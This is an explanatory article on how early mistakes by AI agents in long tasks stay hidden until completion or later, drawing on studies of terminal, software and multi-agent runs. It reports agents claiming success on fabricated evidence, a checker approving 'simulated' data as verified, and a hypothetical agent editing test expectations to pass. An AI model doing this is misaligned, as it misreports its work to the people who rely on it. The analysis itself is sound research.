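# Early Errors in Long AI Agent Tasks That Surface Only at Completion or Later

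## What a late-surfacing error is

A late-surfacing error is a mistake an AI agent makes early in a long task, with effects that nobody sees until the task ends or later. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. A harness is the software that builds the text the model reads, runs its tools and decides when it stops. A step is one cycle of thought, action and observed result. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs from software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest runs reached 200.

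Length matters because at each step the agent takes the results of earlier steps as given. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 the agent ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23, when it tried to record its work and the version-control program git reported that there was no repository there.

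### Mistake, corrupted state and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that people ordinarily call "errors". A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the actual or judged cause of an error. A fault produces an error, the error leads to further errors as the computation continues, and a failure occurs when one of them reaches the boundary where users receive the service.

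*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to agent runs. The typical fault is a mistake by the agent, meaning a wrong decision or false belief. The error is the corrupted state that the mistake leaves behind, such as a wrong belief, file, record or setting that later steps may use. The failure is a result that violates the task's requirements, whether or not anyone has noticed. In the website run, the mistake was the agent's belief that it had entered the repository. The error was the wrong working folder and the pages accumulating in it, and the failure was a repository with no website. Faults can also come from outside the agent, such as defective instructions or a broken tool.

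Corrupted state does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a later operation may overwrite it, or the service may never need the corrupted part. They call an error latent until something detects it. They use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing at all. Rahman and colleagues use the term in a newer sense, for a run that did not solve the task but whose last step looks correct. Such a run can produce a great deal of plausible output.

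Agents also add a difficulty that was less common in older systems. A conventional integrity check confirms that a stored item is intact, but Wang and colleagues observe that this is not enough for an agent, because an intact item may still be false, depending on its origin and meaning. An agent can misread every value in a database column even when the column holds exactly what someone wrote into it.

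Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake when it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. They judge the evidence without hindsight, so an agent that acts sensibly on instructions that turn out to be false has not made a mistake by their definition. The condition about paths is slightly at odds with the rest of their method, which allows a later step to offset a mistake and rescue the run. The sensible reading is that a mistake leads away from a solution unless a later step offsets it.

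### Three moments and two intervals

Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in a failed run. The decisive mistake is the one that, seen in hindsight, determined the failure, and it need not be the first mistake in the run. Lock-in is the point after which the annotators observed no recovery. The first visible sign is the first outward evidence that something is wrong, if any appears. Two intervals follow from these:

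- fix window = lock-in − decisive mistake
- observability lag = first visible sign − lock-in

In the website run, the decisive mistake happened at step 2, lock-in at step 6, and the first sign of the mistake at step 23. The fix window was therefore 4 steps and the observability lag 17, for a total hidden period of 21 steps.

The sign of an error can also appear before lock-in. If a test fails at step 5 and the agent could still go back as late as step 9, the observability lag is −4. The warning then comes early enough to be useful, provided the agent acts on it.

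A run can be locked in even though recovery may still be possible. Zhao and colleagues call a run "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that nobody saw the agent recover, not that recovery was impossible. In the website run, the misplaced pages still existed at step 23 and the agent could presumably have moved them, so the lock-in came from the agent's behaviour. In other runs, an action destroys something that any repair would need, and no change of behaviour helps. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), an earlier work on multi-agent systems, blurs this distinction. It defines a decisive error as an action that puts the system into a state from which failure follows inevitably, but leaves open that later actions might bypass that state. The idea of a fix window depends on that possibility.

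The decisive mistake is even harder to identify. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) proposes a counterfactual test. For each step t in a failed run, the test keeps everything before t, replaces the action at t with the ideal one, and lets the agents continue from there. The decisive step is the earliest t for which the altered run succeeds. The test requires an oracle to supply the ideal action, and because a language model's output varies between attempts, the same correction might lead to success in one rerun but not another. The test may also find no decisive step, for instance when a run contains two independent mistakes, either of which would have caused it to fail. *FALAT* (2026) covers such runs by looking for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would recover the expected output.

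Human annotators follow a looser guideline in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a collection of labelled failures in multi-agent systems. They choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and discuss and vote on uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues used a language model to reread runs from that collection and find the earliest step at which the state had gone wrong in a way that led to the failure. In many runs, that step came before the one the annotators had chosen, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step merely acted on it. Wang and colleagues have no figures for human agreement on these placements, so individual ones deserve some caution. Still, it seems right that a false belief can enter at one step and first do damage at a later one.

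### An invented example: the customer records

Suppose a telephone company asks an agent to move its customer records into a new billing system. The old database stores call times in the company's local time, which is six hours behind UTC, the international reference time. The new system needs only the local date of each call.

At step 7 the agent assumes that the stored times are in UTC, although a settings file it has already opened gives the local time zone. It subtracts six hours from every time before extracting the date, so a call made at 2 a.m. on 1 March enters the new table under 28 February. At step 12 the agent deletes the original column, which it no longer needs. At step 40 it runs tests it wrote itself, and they all pass because they calculate the expected dates with the same six-hour subtraction. The agent reports on 3 March that the migration is complete. On 31 March the company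 prepares its March invoices, and the billing staff find that calls from the first six hours of the month are missing.

The decisive mistake is at step 7. Lock-in is at step 12, because from then on nothing in the new table distinguishes a call wrongly moved to 28 February from one really made that day. The fix window is five steps. The first visible sign comes four weeks after the run ends, in a different piece of software that is working as intended. Avižienis and colleagues include this case in their scheme, in which the failure of one system acts as a fault in the next system that relies on it.

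The invoices were wrong because the agent misread the time zone. The same calls would still have been missing on 31 March if the agent had kept the column. Deleting it affected only whether anyone could repair the dates afterwards.

When lock-in happens depends on what other copies of the data exist. If the company had made a full backup of the old database on the morning of 3 March, before the agent started, the original times would survive there even after the same mistake and deletion, and lock-in would move to the day the backup expires.

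| What the company kept | Lock-in | First visible sign | Observability lag | Can staff still repair the dates on 31 March? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 March (step 12) | 31 March | 28 days | No |
| A backup for 14 days | 17 March | 31 March | 14 days | No |
| A backup for 90 days | 1 June | 31 March | −62 days | Yes |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows, so whether a mistake is recoverable depends on its surroundings as well as the mistake itself, and can't be determined from the run alone. If the agent had tested its work better at step 40, by comparing a few dates with an old printed invoice, the first visible sign of the error would have come on 3 March instead of 31 March. Without a backup, though, even that sign would have come 28 steps after lock-in. A backup can restore the data, but it can't recall an invoice that a customer has already received.

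The example also shows what researchers can miss when they work from recorded runs. This run's log ends with passing tests and a report of success. An annotator who had only the log, and who did not think to check the time zone, would see no sign of the error and might well count the run as a success. Observability lags measured from logs cover only signs that appeared before the log ended, so they mostly leave out errors that surface weeks later.

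### Other ways for a run to go wrong

An immediate crash has no hidden period. If the agent calls a program that does not exist, the system prints an error message in the same step, and anyone who reads the log can see what happened. A crash can still be misleading, however. In the collection of labelled multi-agent failures, Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An error message can also cause a late-surfacing error if the agent misreads it. In another run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the system reported that the program `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required. It created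 the folder elsewhere and then checked the access settings there, which were correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one mistake. An early mistake is therefore a poor predictor of how a run will end. The outcome depends on whether the agent corrects the mistake before lock-in.

Gradual failure is a more serious problem for the whole scheme, because some runs have no decisive mistake to mark. Older software can fail in a similar way, called software aging, when memory leaks or rounding errors accumulate until the program degrades or stops. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of the failed runs in their collection went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive mistake in every one of their 1,184 failed runs, although both collections draw heavily on Terminal-Bench. The instructions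 to annotators probably account for much of the difference, since people who are required to name a decisive step will name one. The guideline in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, for example, requires annotators to settle on a single agent even when none has made an obvious mistake. Findings about the decisive mistake are therefore most reliable for runs that clearly have one, and somewhat doubtful as a description of agent failure in general.

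Deliberate concealment differs from all of these in what the agent reports. The agent in the migration example truthfully tells the company that its tests passed. If a test had failed at step 40 and the agent had altered the expected dates to make it pass, the report would have hidden a problem the agent knew about. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, but in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in. In most of these cases, then, the run was already lost when the fabrication began, so the fabrication does not explain why the original mistake went uncorrected.

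## When the first mistake happens and how long it stays hidden

Three studies from 2026 measured when agents make mistakes and how long it takes for signs of them to appear. They broadly agree that the mistake comes early in terminal work and question answering, and that the run's log often already contains evidence against it. They differ on which step to call the mistake, and their numbers depend a good deal on that choice.

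### Three samples of runs

Zhao and colleagues collected runs of seven models under three harnesses and kept 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that all 21 combinations had attempted. This gave them 610 successful runs to compare with the 1,184 failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then read the run and settled every label. The two agreed almost perfectly on the timing of the decisive mistake, lock-in and first visible sign (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though some of that agreement may come from working from the model's draft. The sample also leaves out 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, so it probably underrepresents runs in which an agent got stuck for a very long time.

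Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 came from terminal work, 565 from software repair and 102 from bioinformatics. Two people independently located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the exact step with a kappa of 0.73. To decide whether an agent had noticed its mistake, the researchers used judge models, which are language models that read and assess another agent's run.

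These two collections overlap. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from the traces published with *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool for locating failures in coding agents' logs, and Rahman and colleagues took much of their software and terminal data from the same traces. Where the two agree about terminal work, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

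The agents in both collections are also dated. Most ran on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and the best combination Zhao and colleagues tested passed 45% of its tasks. Rahman and colleagues report a score of 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single attempt. The task sets may not be identical, but a newer model would probably pass many of the tasks these agents failed. Its remaining failures might begin at a different point, but neither collection can show whether they do.

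Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, the collection of labelled failures described earlier. In those runs, teams of agents answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, following a written protocol. Claude cited the place in the log for every step it named, so readers can check them, but no human annotators repeated the work. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records.

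### Which step counts as the mistake

| Study | Step it marks | Who marked it | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The mistake that determined the failure | Two people, starting from a model's draft | Step 7 (median length of failed runs: 27 steps) |
| Rahman and colleagues | The earliest wrong step, even if the agent later recovers | Two people, with a third for disagreements | Step 7 in terminal work, 14 in software repair, 2.5 in bioinformatics |
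| Wang and colleagues | The earliest mistake whose effects reach the failure | Claude | 0.18 of the way through the run (Who&When only) |

These definitions can place the first mistake at different steps of the invented migration of customer records. Suppose the agent had also loaded the wrong table at step 2 and replaced it with the right one at step 5. Suppose it had also written "times are in UTC" into its plan at step 3, before acting on that belief at step 7. Rahman and colleagues would mark step 2, because they count mistakes that the agent later repairs. Wang and colleagues would mark step 3, because the false belief that spoiled the invoices entered there. Annotators following Zhao and colleagues could defend either step 3 or step 7.

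*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a counterfactual test like the one described earlier, but assumes that the agent makes no further mistakes after the correction. Under that assumption, correcting almost any early slip could lead to success, so this version would probably pick step 2 as well.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with the human labels in Who&When shows how often two definitions diverge. Claude chose the same step as the people in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 (by a median of 3 steps) and a later one in 11. In most of those 11, the people had marked a real mistake that the agents later repaired, while a different mistake caused the failure. This gives some reassurance about using a model as an annotator, but agreement within one step fell from 66% on the short runs to 45% on the long ones, which matter most here.

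### How early the mistake comes

In half of the failed terminal runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs could no longer recover. Among the runs that ever showed outside evidence of a problem, half had done so by about step 16.

A first mistake at step 7 falls in the first quarter of a typical failed run, but the run's length depends partly on how long the agent continues after the run is lost. Zhao and colleagues found that 82% of failed runs continued well past this point, called lock-in. In the typical failed run, lock-in comes at step 12 of 27, so a mistake at step 7 is more than halfway to lock-in. An agent equally likely to go wrong at every step would also tend to make its first mistake early, so the timing alone doesn't show that opening steps are especially dangerous.

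The first mistake tends to come early in the terminal and question-answering runs, but not in software repair. There, Rahman and colleagues recorded it at a median of step 14, in failed runs with a median length of 23 steps. This is probably because an agent repairing software spends its first steps reading code, and their definition of a mistake excludes passive reading.

Rahman and colleagues describe 43% of failures as gradual. In these 588 failed runs, the annotators marked no step as wrong, so the first mistake has no recorded position. Many of the runs may well have gone wrong gradually, but a run in which both annotators overlooked the mistake would be in the same group, and the labels don't distinguish the two cases.

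All of these positions come from somebody reading a finished run and judging where it went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such judgements by running the agent again. For 47 failed runs of a software agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, they reconstructed the state of the files after selected steps and let the agent continue from each one many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. What a step cost the agent is then:

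- drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

If the agent would succeed in 60% of continuations from just before step 9 and in 20% from just after it, step 9 lowered its chance of success by 40 percentage points.

Four judge models marked the first mistake in these runs, using Rahman and colleagues' instructions. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they marked. A human annotator who labelled a smaller set did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. This annotator marked a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs, and in 18 of those the marked step came after the largest drop. These small numbers suggest that people reading a log tend to place the first mistake too late.

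The test can miss mistakes that the agent makes in most attempts, because V(t) reflects what this agent usually does. If an agent misreads the time zone in nearly every attempt, its chance of success is already low beforehand, and the misreading causes little further drop even though it ruins the work. Shen and colleagues also restricted the test to tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes the tasks it always fails. So a marked step with no drop may still be a real mistake, but it is weak evidence that the run was lost there.

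Their results support the idea that many failures are gradual, which they define as no single drop accounting for half of the total loss. Of the 162 steps that the judge models marked, 109 belong to such runs.

### How long it stays hidden

Zhao and colleagues say the first visible sign appears about ten steps after the decisive mistake. They get this figure by comparing the median positions of the two events, step 7 and step 16, which does not give the typical delay within a run. The two measures can differ substantially, as they do for the fix window, the number of steps between the decisive mistake and lock-in. The median positions of those events are about five steps apart, but the median fix window in individual runs is one step. Lock-in came in the same step as the mistake in 39% of runs, while in 239 runs (about a fifth) the agent had more than ten steps to recover. The typical delay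 before a visible sign might likewise be shorter or longer than ten steps. The median of step 16 also excludes runs that never showed a sign.

The last step of a run is a poor guide to whether the run failed. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, though a figure caption in the same paper lists 83.5%. The caption also lists separate rates of 70.7% for software runs and 87.6% for terminal runs.

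Most steps look correct, which makes these percentages less striking. Annotators labelled 89% of steps correct across all the terminal runs, including solved ones, so the last step of a failed terminal run looks correct about as often as any other step. A run whose last step looks correct can still show errors elsewhere in its log. Zhao and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs had received an observable error signal at some point. Somebody who reads only the ending will usually miss the failure, but the full log often contains a clue.

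Wang and colleagues checked their 95 failed runs for an observation or message that contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure. They found one in 68 runs (72%), and in 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. An agent acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. In one of these, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

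In total, the agents had the evidence but didn't use it in 60 of 68 runs (88%). The mistake in the customer records was better hidden, because nothing looked wrong until the invoices. *CodeTracer* also found that coding agents often gathered the right diagnostic evidence and then failed to act on it.

However, the 88% applies only to failed runs. If an agent notices a contradiction, corrects its belief and solves the task, its run is excluded from the sample, so the figure almost certainly overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. The same problem affects another of the study's results. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, and none of these responses fully removed the corrupted state. A response that did remove it might well have led to success, and the sample would then have excluded that run too.

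### Why the agent does not correct it

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive mistakes in the terminal runs to the agent misusing information it had, 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill, and 9.4% to the environment. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, such as the agent's belief in the website run that it had entered the repository. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for another 14.9%. Misuse of information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with a share ranging from 44% to 80%.

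An agent with a false premise can reason sensibly and still get further from the solution, which helps explain why recovery is uncommon. In the runs where Rahman and colleagues marked a first mistake, the agent went on to fail the task 69.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, it never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did notice were usually reacting to an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

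Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent never recovers, never notices the mistake and keeps going. Only 13.7% of runs with a first mistake showed all three. In the rest, the agent recovered, noticed the mistake or stopped.

The pooled recovery rate also depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included, so it is not a general measure of how often agents recover from a mistake. Agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software runs and 19% of terminal runs, a gap that Rahman and colleagues attribute to the richer feedback in software work. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs, which raised the overall failure rate to 69.5%. With equal numbers of software and terminal runs, it would be about 55%.

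Pooling distorts the effect of noticing even more. In the combined data, agents that noticed their mistake appear to recover less often than agents that didn't. The effect disappears when the two kinds of work are separated:

| Kind of work | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Terminal work | 18% | 16% |

Agents notice more of their mistakes in terminal work, where they rarely recover whether or not they notice, so the pooled figures make noticing look harmful. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. The table's software rates are slightly higher than the 72% above, presumably because researchers can judge whether an agent noticed a mistake only in runs with visible reasoning. Rahman and colleagues call their results on noticing and recovery "directional"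 because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. Still, the table gives little reason to expect an agent to recover merely because it has noticed a problem.

Responding to error signals may matter more than receiving them. In the terminal runs, successful and failed agents received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But 92% of the successful runs contained a response to at least one signal, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. This comparison is more useful than looking only at failures, but it is not entirely fair. A successful run never locks in, so its agent has the whole run to respond, while the agent in a failed run typically has one step between its decisive mistake and lock-in. Some of the gap must come from this difference in time.

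Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The most common behaviour, in 28% of runs, was to run checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 24%, the agent recognised that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining effort on the wrong cause. These runs lasted a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In another 15%, the agent kept repeating an approach that had already failed, which accounted for a further 29% of those steps.

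Zhao and colleagues count all of this as wasted execution, although a correct diagnosis might still have saved some of these runs, such as the website one. They also found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, and they suggest capping the effort an agent spends on a repair. But a failed repair can continue until the run ends, so it will tend to be longer whatever the agent does. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a cap would help.

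### Symptoms and origins

An agent that spends 21 steps repairing the wrong cause is usually working on a symptom. People who study failed runs can also focus on symptoms. Many analyses label each failed run by what visibly went wrong, often using MAST, a published list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Wang and colleagues assigned these labels to their runs and compared them with the origins they had recorded. They described each origin by the stage of work where the mistake entered, such as planning or carrying out an action, and by what it corrupted first, such as the agent's beliefs about the task or the messages between agents.

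Each of the ten labels that occurred in at least five runs covered between 4 and 11 different combinations of stage and corrupted state. The label "incorrect verification" is the clearest case. It applied to 44 runs in which an agent had checked the work and wrongly approved it. Their origins were of five kinds:

| What had gone wrong originally | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 |
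| An agent invented a fact, result or input | 16 |
| One agent passed a corrupted task or message to another | 6 |
| An agent misread or dropped an observation | 4 |
| The original instructions were defective | 2 |

Suppose an engineer reads the label and tells the checking agent to examine every answer more strictly. That may help if an agent invented a fact, provided the checker looks for the fact's source. It won't help if the team's manager garbled the question before passing it on, because even a strict checker can confirm a good answer to the wrong question. The engineer would need to fix the handover, but the label doesn't show that the problem is there.

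The same origin can also lead to many different symptoms. A wrong decision about the task during planning was among the three most common origins for each of the ten labels. An engineer who treated each label as a separate problem could build ten fixes for what was often one kind of mistake.

The exact counts, which range from 4 to 11, mean little because labels that apply to more runs have more chances to collect different origins. Claude also assigned both the symptoms and the origins, and Wang and colleagues expect that a human check would change some of the origins. The broader point doesn't depend on the exact counts, and it is supported by Rahman and colleagues' much larger sample. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, make up 45% of all mistakes in that sample but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first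 ones. Someone who counted visible errors would therefore focus mostly on bad commands, many of which an agent issued because it already believed something false.

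## How one mistake reaches later steps

An early mistake can harm later steps in two ways. A later step may use a mistaken result as input, which makes its output wrong even if the agent performs that step perfectly. In the hypothetical migration of customer records, the agent subtracts six hours correctly every time, but the calls still end up under the wrong dates. Past errors can also make an agent more likely to make new ones. The two effects need different remedies, because even a more careful model will compute wrong answers if the table it uses is incorrect.

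### A false belief in the context

The context is the text a model reads before producing its next output, and in most agents it includes the agent's own earlier thoughts and actions. Suppose the migration agent writes "the stored times are in UTC" at step 7. At step 8 it reads that sentence alongside its instructions and tool outputs, and nothing marks the sentence as a guess. By step 20 the agent has written code and column names based on it. The belief now seems well supported, although all of that support comes from the same guess.

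*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a similar case from operating-system work. A shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent misses the error message. It proceeds as if the command had changed the system and issues further commands that depend on that change.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model keeps using a false value in its own history. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. It made no counting errors across 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, at about step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval stated the true count before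 every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval placed irrelevant text before each record, which disrupted the counter in most runs. Serval stated the true count once, after the first counting error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 5 never returned to the right count, 4 recovered for good, 4 recovered but later went wrong again, 1 recovered only briefly, and 1 ended too soon to judge.

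The task required the model to carry its previous count forward, so the model was partly following instructions when it continued from the false number. The reminder also came from a program that had the right answer, and an agent that is wrong about a time zone usually has no such program.

Conversations show a similar pattern. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) examined models that make an early assumption and then fail to abandon it. According to Serval's summary, the models do not recover once they have taken a wrong turn.

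### Errors that lead to new errors

In these cases the model keeps an old error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether old errors also cause new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They wanted to measure how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can make one, so they gave the model both the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total:

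- new total = previous total + number for the word

Turn accuracy counts only new errors, because it scores each addition against the model's own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15. The right answer is 25, but the model outputs 27. If the following word is worth 10 and the model outputs 37, that turn counts as correct, although the true total is 35.

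Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on, so new errors became more frequent.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, and that loss must come from length. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, and that further drop must come from the errors. Because the researchers set the errors themselves, a harder task or a weaker model can't explain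 this further drop.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that size does not reduce self-conditioning, and in one figure caption they claim that size increases it. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

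Thinking mode stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy in the Qwen3 models tested. In this mode, a model reasons at length before it answers, and its reasoning from earlier turns does not stay in the context. Accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not give the same protection.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may benefit from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning. If the benefit comes from dropping that reasoning, it may shrink in a harness that keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the context.

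The researchers also tried two remedies that need no new training. In the first, self-verification, the prompt told the model on every turn to check its previous total and, if necessary, add up all the numbers again. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled the context so quickly that accuracy later collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

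The other remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Accuracy improved as the window became smaller, because the model saw fewer of its own errors. But the window still contains the latest total, so if that total is already wrong, the error carries forward. The method also suits this task unusually well, since the model needs only the latest total, the dictionary and the new word. An agent that still needs something it read at step 3 can't discard that step.

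Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the main experiment because nobody altered the history in these runs, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is still too hard for it.

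### Wrong tables and files

A wrong file can cause errors even after the false belief behind it has left the context. Suppose the migration agent saves its converted calls in a table called `calls_clean`, groups them by month at step 15, and adds up each month's charges at step 20. It does both steps correctly, but the results are wrong because the table is wrong. The table doesn't show which assumption the agent used to make it, and its name suggests that somebody has already checked the contents.

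*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks based on public notebooks from the website Kaggle. In each task, an agent answers about 33 requests in a single notebook, and its variables and tables remain available from one request to the next. In one task about Netflix, at request 24 the agent has to go back to scores it calculated at request 12. If those scores are wrong, the answer to request 24 will be wrong too, however well the agent handles that request.

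In a cascade error, the agent's work on the current request is correct but relies on a wrong earlier result. OpenAI's coding agent Codex classified 3,207 wrong answers from five models. Human annotators relabelled 200 of these without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it 81.5% of the time. Errors specific to long tasks made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of a model's failures, and cascade errors were the largest group among them. Using or restoring the wrong version of an analysis was also common. Forgetting earlier information was rarer, so better memory alone would probably prevent relatively few of these failures.

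The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48% on the benchmark. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Some of this drop must come from later requests being harder, since an agent can be asked to return to an earlier version only after it has produced several. The models averaged 44% on requests that set up a new analysis and 22% on requests that returned to an old one.

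Agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. Xu and colleagues think this is because agents explored and checked less, which would leave early errors in place. Later requests may also need less work because the tables already exist.

Xu and colleagues tested whether deleting wrong tables would help GPT-5.4. They cleared the notebook's variables once during each task but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. Clearing the variables slightly improved accuracy in tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, but substantially reduced it where the agent had been doing well.

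We would expect this pattern if clearing removes good tables as well as bad ones. But the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset, and scores that were low or high partly by chance will tend to move back toward the average on any second attempt. A second run without a reset would show how much of the pattern comes from chance.

### Summaries and handoffs that drop the doubt

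Many agents shorten their own history when it becomes too long, save notes for later, or pass work to another agent. Suppose the migration agent writes at step 7, "The times are probably in UTC, but I haven't checked the settings file." At step 15 the harness prompts it for a summary, and it writes, "Times are in UTC." The summary leaves out the agent's doubt and the mention of the settings file, so there is no sign in later steps that the claim is unchecked or where to check it.

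In one real case, a checking agent reported gyms with "simulated" distances as verified. Notes can also lose information gradually. Sinha and colleagues quote an annotation of an ALFWorld run in which an early memory entry omitted key details. Later entries followed that precedent and also left out which objects the agent had visited and what it had seen there.

A note can also be accurate when the agent writes it and become false later. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that keeps relying on a saved description of a database after someone renames its columns. Some of its queries fail with an error message, while others silently return wrong results. These are individual cases, so it is hard to say how often agents lose a doubt or a detail in this way.

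Adding more notes to the context can also do harm. Serval placed four kinds of text before the records in the ledger task, including the task's own rules and a list of codes the model had already seen. Each caused errors in a counter that had been perfect without it, though the list of codes did help the model recognise duplicates.

### Plans that survive a retry

When an action fails, an agent often changes the action but keeps the plan behind it. Suppose the migration agent searches the new table for calls made at 2 a.m. on 1 March and finds none. It concludes that its search filter is wrong and rewrites it. If the new search also finds nothing, the agent may keep rewriting the filter many times without questioning the dates.

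Sinha and colleagues quote a WebShop run in which the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. They also point to runs in which the agent noticed a failure but, because of its own earlier outputs, blamed the wrong cause. Retrying is of little use in such runs because the agent misunderstands what it needs to change.

Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to separate new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. Only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were new mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. An agent can therefore fix a failed command and still be acting on an earlier mistake.

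### Tests built on the same assumption

An agent that writes its own tests can put the same mistake into both the work and the tests, as the migration agent did. Its tests would have caught a slip in the code, such as subtracting five hours instead of six, but not the mistaken belief that the times needed adjusting at all, because the expected answers were based on that belief.

The passing tests then make the mistake harder to correct. They enter the agent's context as apparent evidence that the dates are correct, and a later summary may describe the dates as tested.

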